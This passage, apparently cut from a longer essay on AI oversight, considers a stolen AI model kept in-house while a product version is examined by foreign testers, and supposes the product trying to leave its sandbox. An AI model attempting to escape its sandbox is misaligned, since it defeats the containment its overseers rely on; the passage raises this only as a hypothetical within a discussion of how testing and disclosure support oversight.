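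These gains would apply to the product. The stolen original would stay in-house, though it might benefit indirectly. If foreign testers found that the product tried to leave its sandbox, the company's engineers would have reason to check whether the original did the same, but they could do so only if someone who knew about the original told them it existed.
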